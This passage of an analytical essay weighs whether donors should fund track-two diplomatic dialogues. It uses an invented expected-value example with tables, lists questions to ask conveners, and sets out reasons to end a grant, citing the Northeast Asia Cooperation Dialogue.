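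The goals of trust and variety also conflict. Founders Pledge recommends repeated meetings of the same people, who will speak more freely once they know one another, but it also wants donors to support a range of opinions. A convener could keep two-thirds of each delegation and replace the rest every year. The newcomers would need time to earn the others' trust, and some of the best conversations might stop when they joined.

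The strictest limits on topics make a meeting safer but less useful. They are worthwhile if the added safety outweighs the lost usefulness, which is easier to judge with numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose a donor is considering a session that costs $300,000 (all the figures here are invented). The donor thinks there is a 1% chance that it will help prevent a dangerous crisis, and values that at $1 billion. The donor also sees a 0.5% chance that the session will do serious harm, valued at $1.5 billion, perhaps by persuading a government to race. Otherwise nothing important happens.

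The expected benefit is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. The expected harm is 0.5% of $1.5 billion, or $7.5 million. After subtracting the grant, the session is worth $2.2 million. The table shows how that result changes.

| Case | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Grant | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $10.0 million | $7.5 million | $0.3 million | +$2.2 million |
| The session costs twice as much | $10.0 million | $7.5 million | $0.6 million | +$1.9 million |
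| The chance of serious harm is 0.7% | $10.0 million | $10.5 million | $0.3 million | −$0.8 million |
| Strict topic limits cut the chance of harm to 0.4% and of benefit to 0.8% | $8.0 million | $6.0 million | $0.3 million | +$1.7 million |

Doubling the cost hardly matters, but raising the chance of serious harm from 0.5% to 0.7% turns a good grant into a bad one, because the break-even point is about 0.65%. In practice, nobody can tell those two risks apart. Even after a thousand similar sessions, the donor would expect five serious harms at the lower risk and seven at the higher, and luck could easily account for the difference.

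This weakens one of the arguments for funding dialogues. Founders Pledge says they cost little compared with other ways of reaching the same officials and can influence several governments at once. A low price is a good reason to choose a dialogue over a more expensive project with the same effects, but it is weak evidence that the dialogue will do more good than harm, because the harm could be thousands of times larger than the grant. Influence over several governments also increases the harm a dialogue could do.

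The topic limits in the last row prevent $1.5 million of expected harm, five times the cost of the grant, but they also reduce the expected benefit by $2 million. With these numbers, the donor should leave the limits out. A precaution that doesn't reduce the benefits is much better value. For example, spending an extra $50,000 on a technical expert at the debrief would be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of serious harm by only 0.004 percentage points.

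A cautious donor might reply that when it is this unclear whether a grant would help or harm, the money should go to charities that reliably do good. This is reasonable, especially when the proposal is a vague one to build trust. The objection is weaker if the convener can name a misunderstanding, the officials who hold it and the person who could correct it.

### Questions before a grant, and reasons to stop one

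The calculation suggests that funders should spend less time on the cost of the meetings and more on finding out how a particular dialogue could go wrong. These questions would help.

| Question for the convener | An answer that should worry a donor |
|---|---|
| Which decision could this meeting improve, and who makes it? | "It will build trust", with no decision or official named |
| Who pays for each delegation, and what else do they fund or own? | The convener doesn't know who pays for the Chinese side |
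| Which other dialogues do the guests attend? | Most already attend two or three on the same subject |
| Who in the room would recognise a technical secret? | Only the person who might reveal it |
| What is the likeliest way for this to do serious harm? | "It's only a conversation" |
| What would make you cancel the next round? | Only a lack of money |

A funder should end a grant at once if it learns that the convener has hidden a donor or a host's known ties to a security service, or that participants have revealed dangerous technical details and the convener won't change the rules. If a government punishes someone for attending, the convener should stop inviting people who face the same danger, even if they still want to come.

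If an official complains about a dialogue, the donor should pause and find out more. The official may have evidence that a participant misled the other side's negotiators, or may simply dislike contact with China. Asking which remark caused the trouble, and when, should help the donor tell which it is. A dialogue can also stop being useful. The donor should let it end if officials on either side have declined every briefing for two years, or if a government channel now does the same work.

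One failed session or hostile newspaper story is usually not enough reason for a donor to withdraw. If donors withdraw at the first bad news, other conveners will learn to hide theirs.

Donors can also stop funding a dialogue without abandoning the people involved. The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue has met annually since 1993, and the Carnegie Corporation supported it with a series of three-year grants. In September 2025 the foundation approved a two-year grant, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *University of California, San Diego* labels "a final grant". This gives the organisers time to look for other donors. If they find none, the remaining money could pay for a last meeting at which participants agree how to reach one another in a crisis and what to do with their notes.
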